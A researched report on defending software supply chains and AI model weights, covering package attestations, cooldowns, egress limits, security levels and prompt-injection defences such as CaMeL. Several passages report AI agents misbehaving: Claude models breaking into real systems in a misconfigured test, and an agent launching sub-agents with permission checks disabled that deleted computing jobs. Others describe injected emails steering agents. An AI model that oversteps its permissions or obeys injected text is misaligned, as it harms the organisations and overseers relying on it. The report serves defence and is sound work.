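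Adoption figures vary widely because they count different things. About 17% of uploads to PyPI in 2025 included an attestation. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest release of packages across four registries and found attestations on only 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro looked only at packages with regular releases and found signed build records for 51.4% of the popular npm packages and 25.9% of a random sample. Registries hold huge numbers of unmaintained packages, so the low figures understate how often a developer comes across a record.

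A record of a release's origin is useful only if somebody checks it. An optional rule in pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, refuses a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release had. The rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own. The rule also can't flag an attack on a project that never published such evidence.

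The rule also blocks legitimate releases. With it switched on, 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages failed to install, 14 of them because of one security fix. A maintainer published that fix by hand in 2023 for users of an older version, and pnpm flags it as a possible takeover. At least 994 public code repositories now make an exception for it.

### Why a valid signature didn't help TanStack

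TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Every malicious version had a valid attestation. The attack was the start of Mini Shai-Hulud, which later reached the mistralai package.

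SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for build systems, explains how this happened. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated check ran the attacker's code with more trust than an outsider's code should get. That code left poisoned files in a cache shared with other automated jobs. When the legitimate release job loaded those files, the attacker's code took the job's short-lived publishing credential from the machine's memory.

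The attestations correctly named the repository, workflow and branch. A signature check verifies that a package came from TanStack's release process, and this one did, so it passed. A stricter check that the package came from the expected build system would also have passed.

A build system that isolates builds from each other could have stopped this attack. npm's attestations meet SLSA's second level, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. The third level also requires isolation, so that one build can't poison another's cache or reach the signing credentials. But isolation wouldn't necessarily have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, where the attacker had the owner's permissions and could change what the release process was supposed to do. Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted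 publishers, and pnpm's rule flags none of them.

Both of the TanStack jobs that published malware failed, because a test caught a problem after the credential had been stolen. SLSA suggests an alert for any package that appears during a failed job, which could have revealed the attack within minutes.

An outsider can also rebuild the package from its public source code and compare the result with the published version. This should have exposed the March versions of LiteLLM, whose malware was never in the source code on GitHub, but often it can't be done. Solarin and colleagues built software to automate the process and tested it on 34,005 packages, leaving out those with no link to public source code. Among Python packages without attestations, it rebuilt 49%, and 65% of those matched the published version, so it confirmed only about 32% overall. The equivalent figure for npm is about 27%.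 Most mismatches they investigated had innocent causes, such as a slightly different version of a build tool, so an alarm for every mismatch would be of little use today.

### Scanning and quarantine at the registry

Once a package reaches the registry, a scanner can check it for malicious code. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, ran 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. Depending on the detector, 44% to 99% of the malicious packages were caught, and 50% to almost 100% of the warnings were correct. No detector was the best on both measures.

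These results look better than they would in practice, because nearly half the packages in the test were malicious. PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of them would have raised about 39,000 false alarms, compared with the little over 2,000 malware reports PyPI handled that year. Someone would have to examine each alarm, or the registry would have to block thousands of honest developers.

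Scanners also become less effective as malware changes. One detector's score fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023, as malware became simpler and looked more like ordinary code. Datadog, which makes one of the better detectors, says that such tools work only when they have rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves. However, attackers had made no attempt to hide about 80% of the malware in the test. Guo and colleagues attribute this to npm's lack of compulsory scanning before publication, which has given attackers little reason to disguise their code.

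PyPI relies heavily on researchers and users to report suspicious packages. Until 2024, its administrators' only option for a malicious project was to remove it, which is very hard to undo, so they had to be sure the project was malicious. PyPI had one full-time security employee at the time and otherwise depended on volunteers (PyPI, 2024). It therefore introduced quarantine, which stops people from installing a project while someone investigates. Quarantine is now automatic if enough trusted reporters flag a project.

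| Attack | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 26 min | About 1 h 17 min | About 1 h 43 min |

The March figures come from PyPI's own incident report. Its total for LiteLLM is somewhat shorter than the three hours given in other accounts, and probably more reliable, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. A communications company's telnyx package was part of the same campaign. Its quarantine was the automatic one, but it took the longest because the system has to wait for people to send reports.

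PyPI responds quickly to malware reports by most standards. In 2025 it dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. Even so, users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in March, or about 780 times a minute while they were available. Hugging Face also quickly removed the models that ReversingLabs reported, but removal doesn't help anyone who has already loaded the file.

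### Fixed versions, checksums and private mirrors

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the March attack defaulted to the newest version. The rest were safe, mostly because their owners had pinned an older version.

Pinning a dependency to a version number alone gives weak protection, because someone may be able to change what the number refers to, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's version labels. A checksum, which is a short value calculated from a file's contents, prevents this. If the file changes at all, the checksum no longer matches and the installer refuses the file. Developers keep versions and checksums together in a lock file.

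PyPI closed a related gap this summer when it began rejecting files added to a release after 14 days (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). A project could previously add files to a release that was years old, so an attacker with a stolen token could have added malware to a version that many people had pinned. Before introducing the limit, PyPI checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found only 56 that had added a file for the latest version of Python more than 14 days after a release. PyPI wasn't aware of anyone abusing the gap, according to SecurityWeek.

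A checksum proves that a file is the same one the developer recorded earlier. If the developer updated the lock file during the two hours when LiteLLM 1.107.0 was available, the lock file would contain the malware's checksum, and every later installation from it would pass the check and install the malware again.

Many large companies keep internal copies of package registries, called private mirrors. A mirror doesn't verify anything by itself, but it gives the company one place to apply its rules and see who installed what. In *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*, Sonatype, which sells a filter for this purpose, recommends filtering at the mirror to hold back suspicious releases until they have been cleared.

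A badly managed mirror can make things worse by continuing to supply malware that the public registry has removed. Guo and colleagues found 4,547 malicious versions in mirrors after npm had deleted the originals, and used them as part of their test set.

### Waiting before installing

With a waiting period, or cooldown, the installer skips any release younger than a set age. This check requires no information about who published the package or how.

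Suppose the insurer waits one day before installing any new release. LiteLLM 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 on 21 October, so the insurer's computers could not install it before 11:40 on 22 October. PyPI quarantined it at 13:23 on the 21st, more than 22 hours before the wait ended. The insurer would never have received the package, even if it had no scanner, checked no signatures and had never heard of the attack. The same is true of any malicious release that is taken down before the wait ends.

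Waiting before installing new releases would have kept out most of the malicious ones that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. They were online for a median of 3.1 hours, and a one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41. A three-day wait would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day wait, because none of those 40 stayed online longer than two and a half days. Nobody knows when the remaining release disappeared. However, the sample includes only attacks that someone discovered and documented.

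| Attack in 2026 | How the attacker published | Would removing stored tokens have stopped it? | Would checking build records? | Would a one-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Stolen PyPI token | Probably | No, the project had no earlier records to compare | Yes |
| axios, March | Lead maintainer's hijacked npm account | No | Yes, unless the attacker had registered a new publisher | Yes |
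| TanStack, May | Hijacked release process | No | No | Probably |
| LiteLLM, October | Hijacked release process | No | No | Yes for the PyPI package |

The axios attack used one of the most popular JavaScript packages, a tool for sending web requests, to install a program that gave the attacker remote control. The last row is qualified because a waiting period in a Python installer doesn't apply to container images, so a company that automatically took LiteLLM's newest image could still have received the October malware.

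Waiting periods used to be uncommon. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. By the end of April 2026, only 135 (9%) had set a waiting period, most often seven days. Many had done so because a security checker prompted them to, which suggests that prompts and defaults strongly affect whether projects set one.

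That count is already out of date, because Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing a new release, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The wait covers only Dependabot's own proposals, so a developer who installs a package directly can still get one that is minutes old. pnpm waits one day by default, but it will install a release less than a day old if no older one fits, unless the user has set the waiting period themselves.

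### Doesn't someone have to install it first?

One objection to a waiting period is that it only works because other people don't wait. If everyone waited three days, the malware might sit uninstalled until then and reach everyone at once. Willison thinks waiting is probably the best defence available at the moment, but still describes it as something people do in hope.

The March attack gives this objection some support. FutureSearch discovered the malware because one of its computers crashed, and PyPI received 13 reports from worried users. If all those users had waited, the crash would have happened later.

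But security companies examine new releases as soon as they appear, and have no reason to wait. One of their researchers reported the October LiteLLM release within half an hour. If everyone else waited, detection would depend more on these researchers and their scanners and might be slower, but far fewer people would be infected in the meantime. People are also unlikely to all choose the same delay.

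The objection is much stronger where few people are looking. The malicious Paperclip skills stayed on their registry for three weeks, so a seven-day wait would not have helped. The poisoned Postmark server may have been available for up to eight days. A patient attacker can also outlast the usual waiting periods on a well-watched project. In 2024, a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program in many Linux systems, went unnoticed for about five weeks.

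### The cost of delayed security fixes

Waiting also delays security fixes, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws. Last April, LiteLLM's maintainers published their advisory on the database flaw on the 20th, and Sysdig first saw an attack on the 26th. If the fixed version came out on the same day as the advisory, a company with a three-day wait would have had it on the 23rd, but one with a seven-day wait would not have had it until the 27th, a day after that attack.

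Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from its waiting period. The exemption works only when Dependabot can identify a release as fixing a flaw, and in this case the advisory reached GitHub's global database only a day and a half before the attack. PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with a scanner for known flaws, so that a company can install an urgent fix immediately. For the insurer, a three-day wait with an exception for named security fixes seems better than a seven-day wait without one.

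### Signed models and inventories of AI components

Model signing works much like package signing. The publisher calculates a checksum for each of the model's files and signs the list, and anyone who downloads the model can check that the files haven't changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model signing software in April 2025. Hugging Face doesn't require publishers to sign their models.

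A signature shows who signed a model and that its files haven't changed since. It doesn't show what data the model was trained on or whether a pickle file contains a collection tool, so a malicious file signed by its publisher will still have a valid signature.

Signing may be more useful inside a company. The insurer could sign its fraud model after training and check the signature each time a server loads it. If an intruder replaced the model in the registry, as Hawkins's team does in its tests, the check would fail unless the intruder could also use the signing key. The key should therefore be kept where people with access to the registry can't reach it. Signing doesn't prevent an intruder from copying the model.

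An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the components of an ordinary program. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework recommends that software producers keep and share records of where every component came from, for example in a bill of materials.

An inventory makes the response to an attack much faster, though it can't block one. When news of the malicious Agent Framework releases came out in November, companies had to work out which of their applications contained the toolkit. This is harder with LiteLLM, which is often included in other software.

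Most inventories list only what a system contains when the inventory is made. A build machine might have installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 at noon on 21 October, had its keys stolen and been deleted ten minutes later. An inventory made the next day would not show that package, so a company also needs dated records of what each build installed.

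## What can controls on tools, permissions and outgoing traffic stop once an attacker is inside?

Some collection tools will get past the checks on packages and models. A company can still prevent the theft if it stops the tool from running, keeps it away from the data, or blocks it from sending the data out. Most of these controls come from office networks, where software and traffic change slowly. They suit research less well, because a data scientist may install several new packages in a morning and copy half a terabyte in the afternoon.

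### Letting only approved programs run

A program allow-list lets a computer run only the software on the list. An intruder who brings Rclone to a claims handler's laptop can't run it, and an infostealer disguised as a video-call add-on can't start searching for passwords. Anthropic has such a list on its employees' devices, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the list and the company's detection software together block "less sophisticated malware".

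Restricting users to a list of approved programs gives limited protection, because those programs can do much of what an attacker needs. Every data scientist's list has to include Python, and the October LiteLLM malware ran inside Python. The list will probably also include the cloud provider's client, which can copy a model out of storage. The attackers behind the Nx compromise used AI assistants that their victims had installed themselves.

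A company could go further and approve individual Python packages, but researchers would then have to wait while someone reviewed each new one. A strict list of approved software makes more sense on the servers that store and run finished models, where software rarely changes, with a looser list on research machines that hold no copies of those models.

### Isolating notebooks and training jobs

Isolation limits what malicious code can reach once it is running. Hawkins advises companies to run notebooks without administrator rights, accept connections only from particular addresses, and limit how long code can run, which also cuts off an intruder's remote connection. Notebooks should fetch passwords from a protected store instead of containing them. He also recommends shutting down rented machines on a schedule and deleting old model files so they can't be stolen.

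The insurer could isolate a training job more strictly than a notebook. It can supply all the code, packages and data the job needs from its own mirror and storage before the job starts, so it can block the job's internet access. Malware in one of the packages could still read the claims, but it couldn't send them out over the internet.

Research often doesn't fit these controls, so teams ask for exceptions. A job may fail at night because a package is missing, or report its progress to a tracker hosted by another company. A time limit that suits a notebook would stop a three-week training run. Each exception is a possible way for an attacker to take data out. When Anthropic described its controls in 2025, it listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among the work still to do.

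Isolation also depends on correct configuration. An error in a third party's test environment let Claude models break into real systems during tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The strictest control on outgoing traffic is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed a study of them to September to free people for other security work. By October it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and it planned to start serving models from isolated environments soon (Anthropic). It hasn't published how much productivity was lost. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that the original plan included physical security to match, but the prototype work largely left that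 out.

### Who may read the weights, and for how long?

Least privilege can be hard to apply to models. The insurer's data scientists need to use the fraud model, so an administrator may give them permission to read its files, which also lets them copy it. It is more useful to separate permission to run a model from permission to read its weights. Nevo and colleagues point out that most work with weights doesn't require flexible access to the full files, so a company can put the files behind an interface that runs the model and returns answers but has no function for copying the weights.

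In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to several of Anthropic's Claude models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's summary, says that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed any weights. Unauthorised use of the models is serious, but without the weights the contractors couldn't keep using them after losing access.

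Researchers who modify a model need its weights. At Anthropic they have to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires automatically. Requiring a second person's approval doesn't stop an attacker who controls both people's accounts. The October LiteLLM attacker got past a similar rule with tokens stolen from two engineers. A physical key is much harder to steal remotely than a token.

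Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use what they steal. A 90-day expiry would have disabled LiteLLM's leaked master key by late August, well before the attacker used it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that privileged cloud users must log in again every hour. But automated attacks can be faster. The TanStack attacker stole a publishing credential and used it within a single job. Malware that stays on a machine can also take each new credential as it arrives.

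Anthropic therefore also rejects sensitive requests from outside approved network locations, even if they carry a valid credential. A thief would have to work from inside the company's network, where the other controls apply. This restriction is easy to apply to a server that never moves, but harder to apply to researchers who travel or rent machines from several providers. Long training runs also need a program to keep renewing their credentials, which makes that program worth attacking.

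### Approved destinations

A company can also limit which outside addresses its machines may contact. The March LiteLLM malware sent data to a lookalike address that a person might not notice, but a firewall that allows only exact matches to approved addresses would have blocked the transfer.

The same firewall would probably have let through the data stolen in the Nx attack and the second wave of Shai-Hulud, because both sent it to public repositories on GitHub, which most development teams need to access. It would probably also let a thief send data to their own account at the company's cloud provider. The rule therefore has to restrict which accounts can receive data, as well as which websites. Anthropic does this for its most valuable files, the model weights, by using its cloud providers' policy systems to prevent anyone from writing them to storage outside its perimeter.

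Researchers keep needing additions to the list of allowed sites, such as a university's website for a dataset or a new registry for a package. Allowing downloads but blocking uploads helps keep large files from leaving, but even a request for a web page sends some data out. The address in that request can easily hold a stolen key, as the attacks that hid private data in image links showed.

### How long would it take to send the data?

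Bandwidth limits restrict how fast data can leave, wherever it is going. The time a transfer takes is

seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 10 megabits per second takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. A 10-kilobyte credential file is 80,000 bits, which takes 0.08 seconds to send even at 1 megabit per second. The table applies the formula to the kinds of data described earlier, ignoring compression and network overhead.

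| Data | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential file, 10 kilobytes | 0.08 seconds | 0.008 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Small fraud model, 5 megabytes | 40 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| A year of the insurer's prompts, 10 gigabytes | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters, 16 gigabytes | 1.5 days | 3.6 hours | 2 minutes |
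| One terabyte of weights or data | 93 days | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3, 1.56 terabytes | 144 days | 14 days | 3.5 hours |

A bandwidth limit protects the weights of large models and very large datasets if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. It does almost nothing to protect credentials, and little to protect small models or a few months of prompts. It doesn't protect most private records either. If the insurer held 200 bytes of personal details on each of a million customers, the whole list would leave in under three minutes at 10 megabits per second. Research know-how can leak without using the network. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to pass on some of it.

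A company can base its limit on how long it might take to notice a theft. If the owner of a model the size of Kimi K3 wanted 30 days to notice before the whole model had left, it would have to keep outgoing traffic below about 4.8 megabits per second. In the Sophos cases mentioned earlier, investigators typically found the intruder less than two hours after the theft. At 10 megabits per second, 9 gigabytes could leave in two hours, which is about 0.6% of Kimi K3 but most of the insurer's annual prompt log.

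The limit has to apply to the organisation's total outgoing traffic, because 100 machines each sending 10 megabits per second could together move a terabyte in 2.2 hours. The calculation should also use the smallest version of the model worth stealing. At 10 megabits per second, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek model described earlier takes 5.3 days to send at 16 bits per parameter, but its 81-gigabyte build takes only 18 hours.

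A chatbot can run under a low limit on outgoing traffic because its answers are tiny compared with model weights. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about four kilobytes, so a 10-megabit connection could in principle carry about 300 answers a second, or 27 million a day. Images, video and network overhead would reduce that a lot. The limit is harder on research teams, which may legitimately need to send a terabyte to another data centre and can't wait the nine days it would take over that connection. The company has to give them a fast private link and make sure that nothing at the far end leads to the internet. Installing new packages is less of a problem because the limit doesn't apply to incoming data.

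### Anthropic's limits since 2025

Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 new security controls, and the company described them as more experimental than the rest. Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken into much of the company would still find it very difficult to take the model weights before being noticed. The company said that setting the limits had already helped by forcing staff to find out what data was leaving the network and why.

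The limits were still in place in 2026. The February report lists them first among ten notable controls and says they make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The August report also lists them. But rud.is notes that Anthropic removed caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version without identifying which six. The 2025 and February documents don't give the rate either, so outsiders can't do the arithmetic above for Claude or tell how close Anthropic is to its goal. There are good reasons to keep such details from attackers, but doing so means customers and governments have to take the company's word.

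Anthropic also expects that as it makes distillation and fraudulent accounts more difficult, attackers will be more tempted to steal the weights.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues published the best-known scale for judging this kind of protection. They interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking model weights in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. A company at Security Level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 is meant to withstand a leading state that has made the company a priority target.

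One of the study's assumptions was that frontier models are large, reaching terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. That still holds for models like Kimi K3. Another was that companies need to keep their models online, which limits how far they can isolate them. Anthropic's plan to serve models from isolated environments will test this second assumption.

The levels are still used, mainly as a common vocabulary. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection from about Level 2 to about Level 4 as models become more capable. AI Lab Watch criticizes the framework for giving no details and treating the levels only as recommendations. The nonprofit effort described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* has brought together more than 50 participants to write a standard for the highest level.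 RAND's 2026 version for research know-how identifies 44 ways to attack that know-how.

Estimates of the leading companies' current security levels are mostly guesswork. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly Level 3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, estimates that most are between Levels 2 and 3. Neither estimate is an audit. Anthropic's "ASL-3" belongs to a separate scale despite the similar name, and it explicitly does not cover defence against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. In August Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against these attackers.

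### Decoys and logs

Attackers can send out credentials too quickly for a bandwidth limit to matter, so defenders need another way to detect the theft. One is a decoy credential, which looks real but grants no access and has no legitimate use. Anyone who tries it has either stolen it or made a mistake.

Suppose the insurer's notebooks contain 20 keys, four of them decoys, and a thief tries five at random. The chance of avoiding every decoy is (16/20) × (15/19) × (14/18) × (13/17) × (12/16), or about 28%, so the chance of an alarm is about 72%. A program that tests every key it finds, as Shai-Hulud did with TruffleHog, is even more likely to try a decoy. The alarm comes after the theft, but it may come before the thief has used the real keys. Decoys work less well in shared research code, where a colleague who copies and runs a notebook may set off a false alarm, as may the company's own scanner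 if it tests the keys. Anthropic says it uses decoys of some kind but gives no results.

Activity logs can reveal an attacker collecting data. Besides the search for model theft described earlier, Hawkins provides a search for accounts that download a SageMaker model and then upload files in its place, which may indicate tampering. The searches found his team's own attacks. He doesn't report how often they flag innocent people, which is an important omission because data scientists routinely list, download and replace models. Logs should go to a separate system as they are written, so that an intruder can't delete them as the October LiteLLM attacker did.

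In tests described in Anthropic's February report, a Claude model that supervises the company's coding agents caught 91% of 187 artificial records of subtle attacks, and 98% and 100% in two smaller sets. The tests covered misbehaving agents, so they don't show how well the model would detect a human thief. In ordinary use it raised about 10,000 alerts a week, and other models had to sort them before a researcher could review a selection. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had found errors in its monitoring and security processes. It considered these errors tolerable for its models at the time but not for more capable ones.

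### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent that follows an attacker's instructions uses programs, accounts and connections that the company has approved. Most of the controls above would not stop it, so the company has to restrict the agent's tools as well.

The simplest restriction on the insurer's claims assistant is to narrow each tool. The search tool could return only the claim the employee has open, and the email tool could write only to the address on that claim. An injected message could still make the assistant send a customer an odd email, but it couldn't make the assistant forward a thousand claims to a stranger.

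These limits must be set where the agent can't change them. In one incident at Anthropic, old instructions led an agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake by the agent, and rud.is reports that the company now has controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

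The insurer can also keep private data away from untrusted text. One agent could read the mailbox without access to claims and pass on only a claim number and a date. A second agent could look up the claim without seeing the email. The second agent would then miss anything else in the email, such as a customer's explanation of why the date is wrong.

A company can require an employee to approve everything the assistant sends outside, but this takes time. If the assistant sent 2,000 emails a day and each took 30 seconds to check, checking them all would take almost 17 hours a day. People under that pressure start approving messages without reading them. Approval works better for rare actions, such as writing to a new address, and it works only if the employee sees the real recipient and the full message instead of the assistant's description of them.

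A check in ordinary software applies its rules the same way every time, and a persuasive email can't change them. It can compare every recipient with the customer database and reject any that don't match. But it must run as late as possible. A check on the agent's request would have missed the hidden recipient that the poisoned Postmark server added, while a check at the mail service could have caught it.

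Filters that use a model to recognise malicious text are weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar methods, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of many of these defences had found attack success rates close to zero.

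### A defence by design

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which assumes that malicious text may fool a model and limits what can happen next. It doesn't try to recognise the text.

1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the garage's email, extracts the estimate, looks up the customer's address and sends the message.
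2. A separate model reads the email and extracts the estimate. It has no tools, so if the email tells it to forward other claims, it has no means of doing so.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks the company's rules before every tool call.

The garage's email can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without access to the email. The email can still contain a false estimate, which CaMeL would deliver. If the email supplied a new address for the customer, the software would have a record that the address came from an outsider and could refuse to send private data there. The protection therefore depends on how good the rules are, and somebody has to write them for each tool.

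The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive. For the insurer's assistant, whose tasks are repetitive, completing about one-twelfth fewer tasks might be acceptable.

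Performance fell further in a later test on less predictable work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, where planning every step in advance is difficult. The planning model had to write out all the possible branches before seeing anything an attacker might control. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones. Injected text could no longer add steps, but an attacker could still alter what appeared on the screen to make an agent follow the wrong branch of the plan.

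## Can attackers' access to the tools be restricted?

The defences described so far leave attackers free to keep their tools and try another victim. Police, lawmakers and companies can also try to cut off the supply of tools, which would help even organisations that defend themselves badly. Their success depends largely on whether an attacker needs the supplier's continuing help. A rented infostealer becomes much less useful when police seize the servers it sends stolen data to, but nobody can switch off a free program that an attacker has already downloaded.

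### What happened after police took down Lumma

Lumma was the most common infostealer in 2024 and 2025, judging by the control servers counted in Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months to 16 May 2025. On 13 May Microsoft filed a case in a US federal court, and the court's order let it seize or block about 2,300 web domains that Lumma relied on. The US Justice Department seized Lumma's central control system and disrupted the marketplaces that sold it. European and Japanese police agencies helped suspend servers in their regions.

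Lumma's main developer is in Russia. According to Trend Micro's *Back to Business*, he wrote on a criminal forum on 24 May that police had never physically seized his server, which was outside their reach. He said they had twice broken in remotely and wiped its disks, including the backups, but his team had regained control.

Measures of how long the fall in activity lasted differ. Trend Micro found that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped only slightly in May and returned to its usual level during June and July. ESET, a security company that took part in the operation, also saw detections climb from June and soon reach levels similar to those before the takedown. But it recorded fewer than 9,000 detections from June to November, down 86% from more than 60,000 in the previous six months.

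ESET's two findings are hard to reconcile. An average month before the takedown had about 10,000 detections, more than the whole following half-year. Any return to earlier levels must therefore have been brief, unless Lumma was already declining by May. The operators may have rebuilt their servers faster than they won back customers, which would partly explain the mismatch. Detections of fake "prove you are human" pages, one of the main ways criminals spread Lumma, dropped from over 1.6 million to under 60,000.

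Lumma's next setback came in September, when someone other than the police published what they said were the names, addresses and bank details of its operators, whose Telegram accounts had also been stolen. Nobody has independently verified the personal details. ESET saw the number of Lumma's control domains fall from 17 September and recover by 7 October, 20 days later. Many customers had meanwhile moved to two competitors, Vidar and StealC, according to Trend Micro. Bitdefender's *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader* describes another surge in Lumma activity less than a year after the takedown.

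### Repeated takedowns

Police have responded with repeated operations against the same market. Operation Endgame, an international campaign that began in 2024, targets services that criminals rent from other criminals. In November 2025 it dismantled an infostealer, a remote-control program and a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), which had together infected hundreds of thousands of machines, according to Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025).

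Eight countries carried out an operation against StealC in June 2026, described in Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). Actions that week against StealC and other malware put 326 servers and 142 domains out of action and recovered 27 million stolen logins, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*. Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026) reports that police dismantled another 102 servers tied to StealC less than five months later. The criminals may have rebuilt their network, or the first operation may have missed those servers.

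| Action | Activity before | Activity after | How long the fall lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumma takedown, May 2025 | More than 60,000 detections in six months (ESET) | Fewer than 9,000 in the next six months | Weeks by Trend Micro's count, about six months by ESET's totals |
| Rhadamanthys takedown, November 2025 | Share of infostealer servers up from about 5% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 (Recorded Future) | A sharp fall in servers | At least to the end of 2025, when the figures stop |
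| StealC takedown, June 2026 | No comparable count | 102 more servers found by November | Under five months, if those servers were new |
| TeamPCP arrests, August 2026 | More than 1,000 organisations compromised, by police estimate | No comparable count | Unknown |

Arrests in Russia are less common, but police there detained three suspected developers of the Meduza infostealer in late October 2025. Meduza's share of the infostealer control panels that Recorded Future detected dropped from over 40% in 2024 to about 5% in 2025. The arrests can't explain most of that decline, because they happened only about two months before the end of the year.

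Takedowns can also help victims by recovering stolen credentials, however long the malware stays offline. The November 2026 operation recovered those of 6.4 million victims, and police are passing them to services such as Have I Been Pwned, where people can check whether thieves had their details. If a data scientist's cloud login is among them, the insurer can replace it before someone uses it.

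### The charges in Australia

In August 2026, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, who they allege were "principal participants" in TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police estimate the damage at more than 500,000 exposed credentials, at least 300 gigabytes of stolen data and hundreds of millions of dollars in repair costs. No court has yet tested the allegations. The investigation began in April, after security companies shared their findings, and took about four months to lead to an arrest.

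The arrests came too late to withdraw the group's main tool, because anyone who saved its source code still has it. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that in May someone published the source code of the third version of the Shai-Hulud worm, and TeamPCP offered a $1,000 prize for the largest supply-chain attack made with it. The group is also hard to disable by removing a few people. Austin Larsen of Google told Krebs that it was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" without a single operator.

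Martin reports that an unidentified attacker compromised LiteLLM again in October, two months after the arrests. This shows that other people can carry out the same kind of attack, but the arrests didn't necessarily fail, because the October attack may have had nothing to do with TeamPCP.

### When is making or having a tool a crime?

Prosecutors don't always have to prove that someone broke into a computer. Both Australian defendants are charged with possessing and supplying data, which in Australian law includes programs, with intent to commit a computer offence. Cyber Daily's *Busted! Alleged Aussie hackers linked to TeamPCP arrested in joint AFP-FBI-WAPF operation* (2026) lists a maximum of three years in prison for each charge. Together, the two charges account for only six of the 56 years that the younger man could theoretically face. One count of dealing with the proceeds of crime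 carries up to 20 years, and a charge of refusing to unlock his devices carries up to ten.

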